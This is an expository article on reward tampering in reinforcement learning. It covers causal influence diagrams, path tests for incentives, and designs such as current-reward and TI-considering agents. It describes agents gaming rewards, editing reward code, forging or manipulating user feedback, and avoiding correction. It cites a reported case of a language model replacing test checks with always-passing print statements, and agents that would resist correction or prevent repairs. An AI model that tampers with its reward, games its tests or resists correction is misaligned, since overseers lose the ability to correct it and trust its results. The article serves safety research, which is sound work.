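# Design changes that remove the incentive for reward tampering, and the incentives they leave behind

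## Reward tampering and the diagrams that show when it pays

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that generates its reward. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which designers express a task as a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. If the agent can rewrite the program that computes the reward, or feed that program false data, doing so may earn more reward than doing the task, and a sufficiently capable agent may learn to do it.

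Designers can protect the program that computes an agent's reward, for example by isolating or encrypting it. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that such defences will keep working as agents become more capable. They propose changing what the agent maximizes so that it gains nothing by tampering. Whether a given change achieves this depends on the causal paths through which the agent's actions can affect what it maximizes. Causal influence diagrams show these paths as arrows, so designers can answer much of the question by tracing them.

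### States, actions and two reward functions

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. Each state also yields a reward Rₜ. A standard agent looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode. How much the state contains depends on where the agent works. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may only need to cover the dirt and the furniture. For an agent that acts in the wider world, it may have to cover everything physical, including the computer that calculates the reward.

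*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between intended and implemented reward functions. It does not assume, as textbook treatments do, that maximizing the designer's chosen rewards amounts to doing the task. The intended reward function would encourage the task the designers want done. The implemented reward function is the one running at a given time, typically as a program on a nearby computer. Both have the same form R but different parameters Θ. The agent receives Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), whereas the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗). The implemented parameters have a time index because they can change, either when the user legitimately updates them or when the agent tampers with them.

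The reward process turns the state of the world into the number the agent receives. It consists of the sensors, the implemented reward function, and any user feedback that trains or corrects that function. A standard agent maximizes the output of this process, so the intended reward affects its choices only to the extent that the output matches it.

### Tampering with the function, tampering with its input, and gaming

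Reward-function tampering is inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function or on the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues define "inappropriate" by reference to the conditions under which designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually, such as the agent leaving the source code alone and not interfering with the user's corrections. The agent tampers when it influences the implemented function by violating one of these conditions. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets players run arbitrary code with a particular sequence of moves, so a capable player could in principle rewrite the score from inside the game. In a hypothetical case that involves feedback, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer forges one to install a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

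In 2021 the same authors wrote that current agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that judgement is now dated. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a language model write access to the environment that graded its code, and during training the model rewrote the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. The researchers provided this access on purpose, and they caution that it is not typical of production coding systems. Their result shows that a present-day model can find and use such a route where one exists, but not how often one exists outside the laboratory.

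Input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function receives about the world but leaves the function itself intact. For example, a self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might discover a way to appear to be at its destination and stop driving. The definition again has to allow for harmless variation, because a camera's picture changes whenever the robot carrying it turns its head, which isn't tampering. The definition therefore depends on the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reward function's input. Designers accept some variation in this relationship, and an agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the accepted range, for example by taping a photograph of a diamond to the camera lens.

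In gaming, the agent exploits a badly written reward function without interfering with the reward process. A standard example is a boat race where the designers want laps of the track but the reward function gives reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted this and several other small test environments into text and gave them to language models. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and straight back off it, collecting reward without getting round the circuit. Nothing had interfered with the reward function or the information it received about the board; the function rewarded the wrong behaviour. The prompts withheld the objective, however, so some of this may not be exploitation. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average score on the hidden measure of performance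 rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of a maximum of roughly 45. It had presumably failed earlier in part because it didn't know the task.

A second environment in the same suite is closer to input tampering. The agent's job is to water tomatoes, but it can also alter its observations so that dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it observed and 3.41 on the hidden measure. Çağatan and Zhao describe this gap as consistent with exploiting the observation channel.

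These categories overlap somewhat. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a special variety of gaming, since a reward function given false inputs rewards the wrong thing, but they place gaming in general outside reward tampering. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses the same distinction. It is useful because fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the others. An agent with no reason to tamper will still exploit a reward function that rewards the wrong outcome.

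A bare Markov decision process contains states, actions and rewards, but it doesn't show whether an agent has tampered with anything. The modeller has to specify which part of the world is the implemented reward function and under what conditions it should come to match the intended one. Drawing a diagram requires the modeller to do at least the first of these explicitly.

### Drawing the situation

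A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes with three kinds of node. Square nodes represent the agent's decisions, diamond nodes represent what the agent maximizes, and round nodes represent every other variable, treated as chance events. The arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a round or diamond node means that one variable can causally affect another. An arrow into a square node, usually dotted, is an information link. It marks something the agent knows when it decides, and the agent's policy can depend only on what it knows through these links. The diagram itself contains no numbers. To calculate with it, the modeller adds a probability distribution for each round and diamond node, given the nodes with arrows into it, and the agent's policy determines the decisions.

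*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. In the diagram, the system's choice of posts is the square node, the user's opinions are a round node, and the number of clicks is the diamond. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to earn clicks by the direct route. The indirect route could give it a reason, for example, to make users more emotional if emotional users click more predictably.

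Reward tampering has the same structure. In the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward. To represent a reward function that can be modified, the modeller adds a round node Θₜ at each step for the implemented reward function, with an arrow to that step's reward, and a single round node Θ∗ for the intended reward function. Four arrows enter Θₜ₊₁. One comes from Θₜ, because programs tend to stay as they are. Another comes from Θ∗, because the user's corrections reflect what the user wants. The other two come from the previous state and action, because events in the world, including the agent's actions, can change the program.

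In a three-step episode, the agent's first action can affect later rewards by changing the world, along A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. It can also affect them by changing the reward function's parameters, along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. On the mixed path A₁ → S₂ → Θ₃ → R₃, the agent first changes the state, which then changes the parameters. Users benefit from the states and seldom from the parameters themselves, so designers want all the agent's reward to come through the states alone.

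### The path test

An agent has a control incentive on a variable X if it has reason to influence X because doing so changes its payoff. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains informally that the agent must be both interested in X and able to control it. An agent might do better if gravity were weaker, but it has no control incentive on gravity because none of its actions affect gravity.

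In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues make the idea exact with a counterfactual. Take an optimal policy, and let U be the total payoff it earns. Now consider some other decision d, and let X(d) be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Put that value in place of the real one, let its consequences unfold, and leave the agent's actual decision to work through every other channel as before. Call the resulting payoff U(X(d)). There is a control incentive on X, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy

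E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

In the recommender example, let X be the user's opinions. Then U(X(d)) is the number of clicks that the posts actually shown would have received if different posts, d, had shaped the user's opinions. If the expected value of U(X(d)) differs from the expected number of clicks without this change, the choice of posts affects the payoff through the user's opinions.

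A reviewer can rule out an incentive without calculating these expectations. A theorem shows that a single-decision diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the payoff. "Admits" means that at least one set of probability distributions compatible with the diagram produces the incentive. If the diagram has no such path, the design therefore has no control incentive on X, but finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

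If no path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the payoff, then either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect the payoff. In both cases U(X(d)) equals U whatever the probabilities are, so there is no incentive. This holds however clever the agent is, as long as the arrows are right.

The presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but the actual distribution for Y may not depend on X at all. If the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by using the routes through Θ₂, even though they are all still in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that an incentive is absent. The diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is, so the graph looks the same even if one path is worth a thousand times more to the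 agent than another.

The guarantee also depends on the diagram being accurate. A designer who believes that a player can't alter a game's code will draw no arrow from the player's moves to the scoring program, but the Super Mario bug lets those moves change the program anyway. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give this kind of case as a reason to also examine variables that the agent would benefit from controlling but, according to the model, cannot influence. Many of the arrows are still easier to know than causal relationships in, say, medicine, because they follow directly from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective.

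An agent with no incentive to change X may still change it every time it acts, as a by-product of something else. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build a training method on the path test and warn that the resulting agents may still affect variables they have no incentive to control, even systematically.

The theorem covers one decision, while a Markov decision process contains a series of them. One can either treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision or fix a policy for the later steps in advance. For the second approach, Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. Later actions then behave like ordinary chance nodes, and the test applies to the action under examination. The model includes an assumption about which objective the later actions will serve, and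 different assumptions can give different incentives. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the underlying models towards economics and computing systems, and lists reward tampering among the problems that earlier versions have been used to analyse.

### When only information is left to gain

Some paths to the payoff run through the agent's own later actions, and these should be interpreted as weaker incentives. Everitt and colleagues explain why with the example of a fitness tracker. A program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's activity, which the program cannot observe, but it has a step count. The program would benefit from raising activity because activity affects fitness directly, while the step count affects fitness only through the program's recommendation.

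The program would gain nothing by inflating the step count. It could issue the same recommendation without the false reading, and a false reading makes it harder to choose well. A firmware update that made the tracker's count more accurate would help, because a more accurate count supports a better recommendation. If the program also received an estimate of walking distance computed only from the step count, improving that estimate wouldn't help, because it contains no information that the step count lacks.

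If every path from a variable to the payoff passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else that affects the payoff. The agent already chooses those later actions, so it does not need to manipulate an input to control them. With several time steps, the structure is A₁ → O → A₂ → R, where a hidden quantity Z affects both the observation O and the reward R. The agent may then use A₁ to make O a better guide to Z, for example by walking around an obstacle that blocks its view.

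The argument assumes that the later action serves the same payoff as the earlier one. If a different reward function will govern the agent tomorrow, the agent can steer tomorrow's action by changing what that action responds to, and the exception no longer applies. Even when the exception applies, it does not limit how the agent obtains its information. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences.

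### Rocks and diamonds

The running example in the reward-tampering paper is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. This board holds rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them, and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two special tiles hold the parameters of the implemented reward function, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each set to +1 or −1. At every step the agent receives

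Rₜ = (diamond parameter) × (diamonds in goal area) + (rock parameter) × (rocks in goal area).

When the agent stands on a parameter tile, the sign of that parameter flips. A third special tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can walk over or around any of the three tiles.

The episode begins with the wrong reward function, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designers want the agent to pass the user, receive the correction and then gather diamonds. They therefore require that it neither walk around the user nor step on the parameter tiles. An agent that avoids the user alters nothing on the board, but it keeps the faulty reward function in force. Under the definition, this is tampering just as much as flipping a sign is.

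Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal standard agent here sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The agent loses a point per step for each diamond in the goal area under the initial reward function, and for each rock under the corrected one. With both parameters at +1, it gains a point for either. Only one parameter has the wrong sign for this at the start, so the agent needs just a single step on the diamond tile, provided it also avoids the user. That step moves no rock or diamond, and it benefits the agent only through the path from action to implemented reward function to reward.

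Everitt and colleagues also ran an experiment in an earlier version of the gridworld, where the rules appear on the board as words that the agent can push, a mechanic borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The initial reward function correctly rewards collecting diamonds, but the board contains more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most reward by first pushing the reward word to make rocks count and then gathering rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered this. It collected more reward than an agent whose objective removes the tampering incentive, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The experiment clearly demonstrates the incentive, but because an agent on such a small board can find the tampering move by trial and error, it is a poor guide to how soon an agent in a larger environment would find an equivalent.

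## Listing the tampering paths and deciding what a cut changes

Before removing an incentive to tamper, a designer has to know where the agent could tamper. The designer can find out by starting at the reward and following the diagram's arrows backwards to one of the agent's actions. Usually, more than one route connects them.

### The routes from action to reward

The shortest tampering path runs through the program that computes the reward, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Everitt and colleagues imagine a reinforcement learning system that administers a computer network. While examining a suspicious process, it notices that one variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It raises that variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the value again. A reviewer should look out for this last step, because an agent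 that has gained from tampering also has a reason to prevent repairs. An agent may also corrupt its reward function by accident while rewriting its own code to become more capable.

The route is longer when users train the reward function. In online reward modelling, users give feedback while the agent works, for example by saying which of two behaviours they prefer, and a learning program turns the feedback into the implemented reward function. If D₂ is the feedback at the second step, the route is A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂. Designers use this method partly to combat gaming, since a user who sees the agent exploiting a flaw can correct the flaw. But it also lets the agent influence the feedback. In another of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an AI system that runs a city learns what residents want through a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon approves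 all its own actions, including filling in the form.

This route also appears in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board. The intended reward signs for rocks and diamonds are set at random before the episode, and the agent can ask either of two people about them. The expert reports the true signs, while the fool always reports +1 for both. The learning program accepts whichever answer it gets. Ignoring the walking involved, asking the expert can never earn the agent more than asking the fool, because the fool's answer makes every object count in the agent's favour.

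This kind of influence can occur even when every answer is true. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values from a programmer and can predict the programmer's replies. If the agent expects an unwelcome answer to "Should I do action A?", it may not ask, or it may phrase the question to get a different answer. Its present values then partly determine its future ones. A reviewer who checks only for forged or mistaken feedback would miss the problem, because every reply might be sincere. Armstrong argues that starting the agent without any values wouldn't solve this, because it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learn.

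On the input route, the agent's action affects a sensor's observation, which in turn affects the reward. In a further version of the gridworld, the reward function's input covers only the nine tiles at and around the agent's position. The agent can visit a special tile to cover one of the nine with a picture of a diamond, which then moves with the agent. It can fill the whole view with false diamonds and walk to the goal area to collect the maximum reward. But the agent sees through the same camera, so it would do well to scout and memorise the way to the goal area first. Sharing a sensor therefore gives the agent some reason to keep it accurate, which disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

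The remaining tampering path is to change what users want. A social network that maximizes "likes" might gradually wear down a user's judgement until the user likes whatever it shows. Everitt and colleagues class this as feedback tampering and label the example "possibly real". It deserves a separate entry because the user may be truthfully reporting a preference that the system has changed. The diagram in the previous section has no arrow into Θ∗, the intended reward function, so the path test will show no incentive to change it, however easily a real user's preferences can be changed. A reviewer who thinks they can be changed has to add that arrow before applying the test.

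Some systems have other controls that belong on the list, such as a shutdown signal or human enforcement. The path test applies to these too, although they may lie outside the reward process. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) surveys earlier research, including work on agents that interfere with a shutdown signal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an instrumental incentive to modify it.

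### Changing the objective or securing the world

A designer who isolates or encrypts the reward program changes the agent's environment to try to remove the arrow from the agent's actions to the program. The designs in the following sections leave that arrow in place and instead change the agent's objective so that it no longer depends on the part the agent could tamper with.

It therefore helps to draw two separate diagrams, one of what can happen in the world and one of what the agent's objective counts. A design change edits only the second. In the experiment with words that the agent can push, Everitt and colleagues note that the reward description can still change after they have modified the agent's objective. Their agent begins by collecting diamonds, following the words on the board. If it accidentally pushes the reward word, it may switch to collecting rocks. The agent had no incentive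 to push the word, but an accidental push has the same effect as a deliberate one.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, user correction and accidents by what initiates the change. Removing the incentive to tamper addresses only changes the agent makes for its own gain. Accidents and attacks by outsiders can still happen, and some designs leave the agent with no reason to guard against them.

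Securing the world would also cover some of those cases, but Everitt and colleagues doubt such defences, as mentioned earlier, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most of them. An agent that maximizes its received reward still stands to gain by getting through, and it gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Greater capability gives an agent no new reason to attack the reward program if its payoff doesn't depend on the program's later state. The doubt about defences is a judgement about how they and agents' capabilities will develop, not a theorem, and it leaves open how long a particular defence would last.

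A designer also can't isolate everything. Users need access to the reward function to correct it, and many agents need to interact with users to be useful, so the designer has to keep open the channels through which an agent could tamper with users' feedback or preferences. Encrypting the reward program, for example, doesn't stop an agent from influencing the people who hold the key.

Changing the objective has a weakness of its own, because incentives alone don't determine what a particular system will do. Everitt and colleagues study incentives because incentives indicate how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability, but they acknowledge that behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed. A trained agent may fail to find a form of tampering that would serve its objective, or it may have learned a habit of tampering that its stated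 objective no longer rewards. Isolation can still help against such habits and against accidents, and a designer can combine it with a changed objective.

The changes to the objective fall into four broad kinds:

- **Use the current value.** Score imagined futures with the reward function in force now, whatever function will be in force later.
- **Use a hidden or counterfactual value.** Score them with something the agent can learn about but cannot alter, such as a fixed intended reward function or the feedback that a default policy would have received.
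- **Remove chosen paths.** Count only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal routes.
- **Shorten the horizon.** Judge each action separately, so that the agent gains nothing now from the later rewards that tampering would bring.

### Easy and hard wireheading

Much of the literature calls these problems "wireheading", but usage varies. *Causal Machine Learning* uses the term only for rewriting the source code of the reward function. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* uses it more broadly and distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one.

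The easy problem is the standard agent's incentive to interfere with the system whose output it predicts and tries to maximize. The solution is for the agent to evaluate its plans directly with its current reward system. The unaltered system then scores any plan to alter it, so the alteration itself adds nothing to the score. Demski calls agents that do this observation-utility agents, and they correspond to the current-value designs in the list above. The easy problem thus matches the tampering path through the reward function's code.

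The hard case is an agent that is supposed to maximize something like how much a human likes its plans. Designers can't give the agent a finished program for this quantity, so they have to define it in terms of what people say or do. Demski notes that such definitions are usually open to manipulation, and this is the problem on the feedback and preference routes. Better learning wouldn't be enough to solve it. According to *The Pointers Problem*, an agent that learned well and shared our concepts could still face perverse incentives if we told it to maximize human values it remained uncertain about.

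Input tampering doesn't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a system learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building, and the agent tries to bring about whatever the system recognises. Demski points out that both a standard agent and an observation-utility agent would have an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The observation-utility agent is using its present evaluation system as the designers intended, but the video gives that system false information about the world. The solution to the easy problem therefore doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with inputs.

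The designers could respond by training the recognition system on examples with a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures. Demski doubts that this would work, because nobody can list all the necessary examples in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning while the recognition system stays fixed. Punishing a reinforcement learning agent for meddling with its reward circuits has the same problem, because each penalty covers only a trick that someone has already thought of. A change of objective can make a whole series of such patches unnecessary, although Demski expects designers to end up patching new problems at a higher level.

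For the hard problem, Demski considers agents that maximize human approval of each individual action and do not plan to increase approval overall. This shortens the agent's planning horizon, so it has no reason to act now to make a person easier to please later. However, the designers still need to trust the agent's learned model of human approval, and the agent may have trouble competing with systems that plan ahead.

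### A worked example

We can compare the designs using a small example, a simplified version of the rocks-and-diamonds board. The example and its numbers are made up for illustration.

The agent makes two moves. At the start, the implemented reward function gives +1 for each rock collected and −1 for each diamond. The user wants the opposite signs. For its first move, the agent can

- pass the user, who corrects both signs, at no cost;
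- go round the user and keep the present reward function, at a cost of 0.5; or
- set both parameters to +1, which also avoids the correction, at a cost of 0.5.

For its second move, the agent can collect three rocks, two diamonds, or all five objects. It knows all this in advance. After the second move, a standard agent receives its reward from whichever reward function is then in force and subtracts the penalty for the first move.

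| First move | Signs afterwards (rock, diamond) | Three rocks | Two diamonds | All five | Cost | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | −1, +1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Go round the user | +1, −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Set both to +1 | +1, +1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If the agent accepts the correction, it does best by collecting the diamonds, for a total of 2. If it goes round the user, it collects the rocks and gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it edits the parameters, each of the five objects counts as +1 and it gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The standard agent therefore edits the parameters and collects everything. By the user's intended signs, the five objects are worth 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 2 for the diamonds alone.

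The first move doesn't affect which objects are available, so apart from the half-point penalty, the three totals differ only because the first move determines which reward function scores the second. Setting the parameters uses the route through the code, and going around the user blocks feedback. The example has no sensors and the user's wishes are fixed, so it can't be used to test a design against input tampering or changes in the user's preferences.

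Securing only one route can make the outcome worse. Suppose the designer puts a barrier around the parameters that raises the cost of editing them from 0.5 to 3. Editing now yields only 2, so the agent goes round the user for 2.5 and collects the rocks. By the user's intended signs, that outcome is worth −3, compared with −1 without the barrier. To make the standard agent accept correction, the designer would have to raise the cost of editing above 3 and the cost of going round the user above 1. With ten times as many rocks and diamonds, those thresholds would rise to 30 and 10. The barriers therefore have to get stronger as the task becomes more valuable, even if the agent gets no better at breaking through them.

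## Judging the future by the current reward function

Suppose an episode ends at step m and the agent is now at step k. A standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Each future state counts for whatever the reward function running at that time will give it. Under current-reward optimization, the agent instead maximizes the expected value of

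R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The agent predicts the states that each plan would bring about and evaluates them with its present reward function. It ignores the rewards that any later function would give. It can't improve its score by changing Θₖ either, because Θₖ is already fixed when the agent chooses Aₖ. In the diagram, R₂ now has an arrow from Θ₁ instead of Θ₂, which removes the tampering path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

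In the worked example, setting both parameters to +1 and collecting all five objects earned the standard agent 5 points before the penalty. The initial reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Under that function, the same five objects are worth 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent no longer gets credit for the edited signs.

When the agent reaches step k + 1, it plans again using Θₖ₊₁, so users can still redirect it by updating the reward function, unless the agent has prevented the update.

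### From Gödel machines to self-modifying agents

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward-function tampering, while designing agents that can rewrite their own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that runs an ordinary problem-solving routine alongside a search for proofs. The program rewrites its code only when the search finds a proof that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. It can also rewrite its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

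This rule protects only the utility function. The typical utility function in Schmidhuber's paper is the expected sum of future reward inputs, so a machine that could corrupt those inputs might prove that doing so was useful. The rule also makes the machine pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey introduced the observation-utility maximizer, which solves Demski's "easy" wireheading problem. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Dewey also pointed out that such an agent can still learn its utility function, starting from a range of candidates that humans specify. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists Dewey's version among the proposals it considers speculative or vague.

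Also in 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled agents whose actions can change the program that selects their future actions. Bill Hibbard used a similar model in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and proved that his agent would not modify itself. His proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value. Hibbard thought this reasonable because an agent has no reason to make the effort if nothing improves. But the assumption leaves open what an indifferent agent would do.

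### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) address that gap in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, the agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the utility function that will direct its next step. They deliberately overstate the agent's power by letting it make any modification at any time. If an agent with this much freedom has no reason to misuse it, a less capable agent shouldn't either.

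The paper compares three agents that differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in who they expect to make later choices.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future utility functions | Either present or future policy | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
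| Realistic | Present utility function | Future policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent has the same flaw as the standard agent in the worked example. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of each later step. An agent that changes its utility function to always return 1 therefore expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it make this change with a command. Once it does, it has no reason to play well, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from reversing the change.

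The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current policy will stay in control. It therefore values two actions equally if they have the same effect on the outside world, even if one also wrecks its program. It doesn't try to change its program, but may do so by accident. For example, a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock.

The realistic agent recognises that modifying itself will change what it does later, and it judges the results by its current utility function. In the chess example, it foresees that a later version with constant utility would play badly, so it does not change the function. The general theorem states that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

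The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the policy has been optimal so far and the agent considers replacing it with one that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so the replacement has a lower expected value than the original policy, and an optimal agent would not choose it.

The 2016 theorem strengthens Hibbard's result. Hibbard showed that an optimal non-modifying policy exists, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent reaches, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly in a situation its own choices rule out.

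The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it. It also defines success by the original utility function, which may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken function. If learning works by changing the utility function, the agent will want to stop itself from learning. It may even remove its own exploration routine, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

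### When the preferred plan changes

A current-reward agent may switch plans whenever its reward function changes, a problem called time-inconsistency. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Economists know the problem from the way people discount delayed rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day would rather have $100 at once than wait a day for $110.

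In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent never receives a reward because it keeps changing its plan. It can stop immediately for a reward of 1/2, one step later for 2/3, two steps later for 3/4, and so on, but it considers only the rewards of the present step and the next one. At the first step it plans to wait and then stop for 2/3. At the second step it prefers to wait again for 3/4, and this repeats forever.

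An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for the change by treating each later version of itself as a separate player with its own goal. Suppose that at step one an agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps one, two and three, but at step two it will give weights of 3 and 1 to the remaining two rewards. At step one, it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, which is worth 2 × 4 = 8. Or it can take a reward of 1 and choose again at step two, where it can get either 3 at that step, or 1 at that step and 3 at step three.

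By the first step's weights, the patient option is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, more than the guaranteed 8. But the agent at the second step will value taking 3 immediately at 9 and waiting at only 3 + 3 = 6. It will take the 3, leaving the first-step agent with 2 + 3 = 5, so the first-step agent does better by taking the 8.

Reasoning this way, from the last choice to the first, is called backward induction. In the cases Lattimore and Hutter study, it doesn't always give a single answer, and some solutions can be worth more to the agent than others. For example, a later version of the agent may be indifferent between two actions when the choice matters a great deal to an earlier version. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to avoid time-inconsistency where possible.

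### Planning around a changing reward function

A TI-considering agent applies the same reasoning to changes in its reward function. It corresponds to the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. A TI-ignoring agent instead plans as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions.

The TI-considering agent needs a model that predicts both future states and future reward functions. The algorithm in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper works as follows:

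1. Begin with the last decision. For every possible state and every reward function that could then be in force, find the action with the highest expected score under that function.
2. Go back one step. For each state, reward function and action, predict what happens next, assuming that later decisions follow the choices already found.
3. Score all the resulting states with the reward function in force at this earlier step, and record the best action.
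4. Repeat until reaching the present.

If θₖ is the reward function being considered at step k, the quantity to maximize in the third step is

Q(sₖ, θₖ, aₖ) = E[R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ) | sₖ, θₖ, aₖ, later policies].

Ordinary planning algorithms can pass the value of a later state back to the step before. Here the later value may come from a different reward function, so the algorithm keeps only the later choices and scores their results again with the current reward function. It has to do this for every reward function that might be in force, which makes the calculation larger.

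The worked example has two moves. For each first move, the agent predicts what it will collect under the resulting signs. It then values those objects using the starting signs, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds.

| First move | Collected at the second move | Value by the starting signs | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | Two diamonds | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Go round the user | Three rocks | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
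| Set both to +1 | All five objects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The TI-considering agent goes around the user and collects the rocks. Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal agent of this kind also gathers rocks on the full rocks-and-diamonds board, avoiding both the user and the parameter tiles.

The outcome in the worked example is worth −3 by the user's intended signs, compared with −1 for the standard agent that edited its parameters. The new objective removes the gain from editing but gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid correction. The agent would prefer correction to going round the user only if the detour carried a penalty of more than 5, the difference between 3 and −2, instead of more than 1. Even then, it would edit the parameters unless editing carried a penalty of more than 3, because the edit does less damage than the correction when judged by the agent's starting signs.

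The same agent behaves well if the reward function is correct from the start. With −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, it can pass the user without losing reward, keep the signs as they are and collect two diamonds for a total of 2. If it set both signs to +1, it would later collect all five objects, which are worth a total of −1 under its starting function. The standard agent would still make that edit, because it would receive 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

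### The path that remains

The agent's first action no longer affects its payoff through the reward function directly, but it can still do so through a later decision:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The first action, A₁, affects the next reward function, which determines what the agent will try to achieve with its second action, A₂. Because the two actions may serve different reward functions, Everitt and colleagues draw them as the decisions of two separate agents. The second agent's action changes the state, and the first agent scores the new state with Θ₁.

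The first agent can therefore gain more than information from this path. It can improve its score by making sure that the second agent has the right goal, and the best way is to keep Θ₂ equal to Θ₁. A new function would work equally well if every policy that is optimal under it were also optimal under the old one. For instance, doubling all the rewards would leave the agent's choices unchanged.

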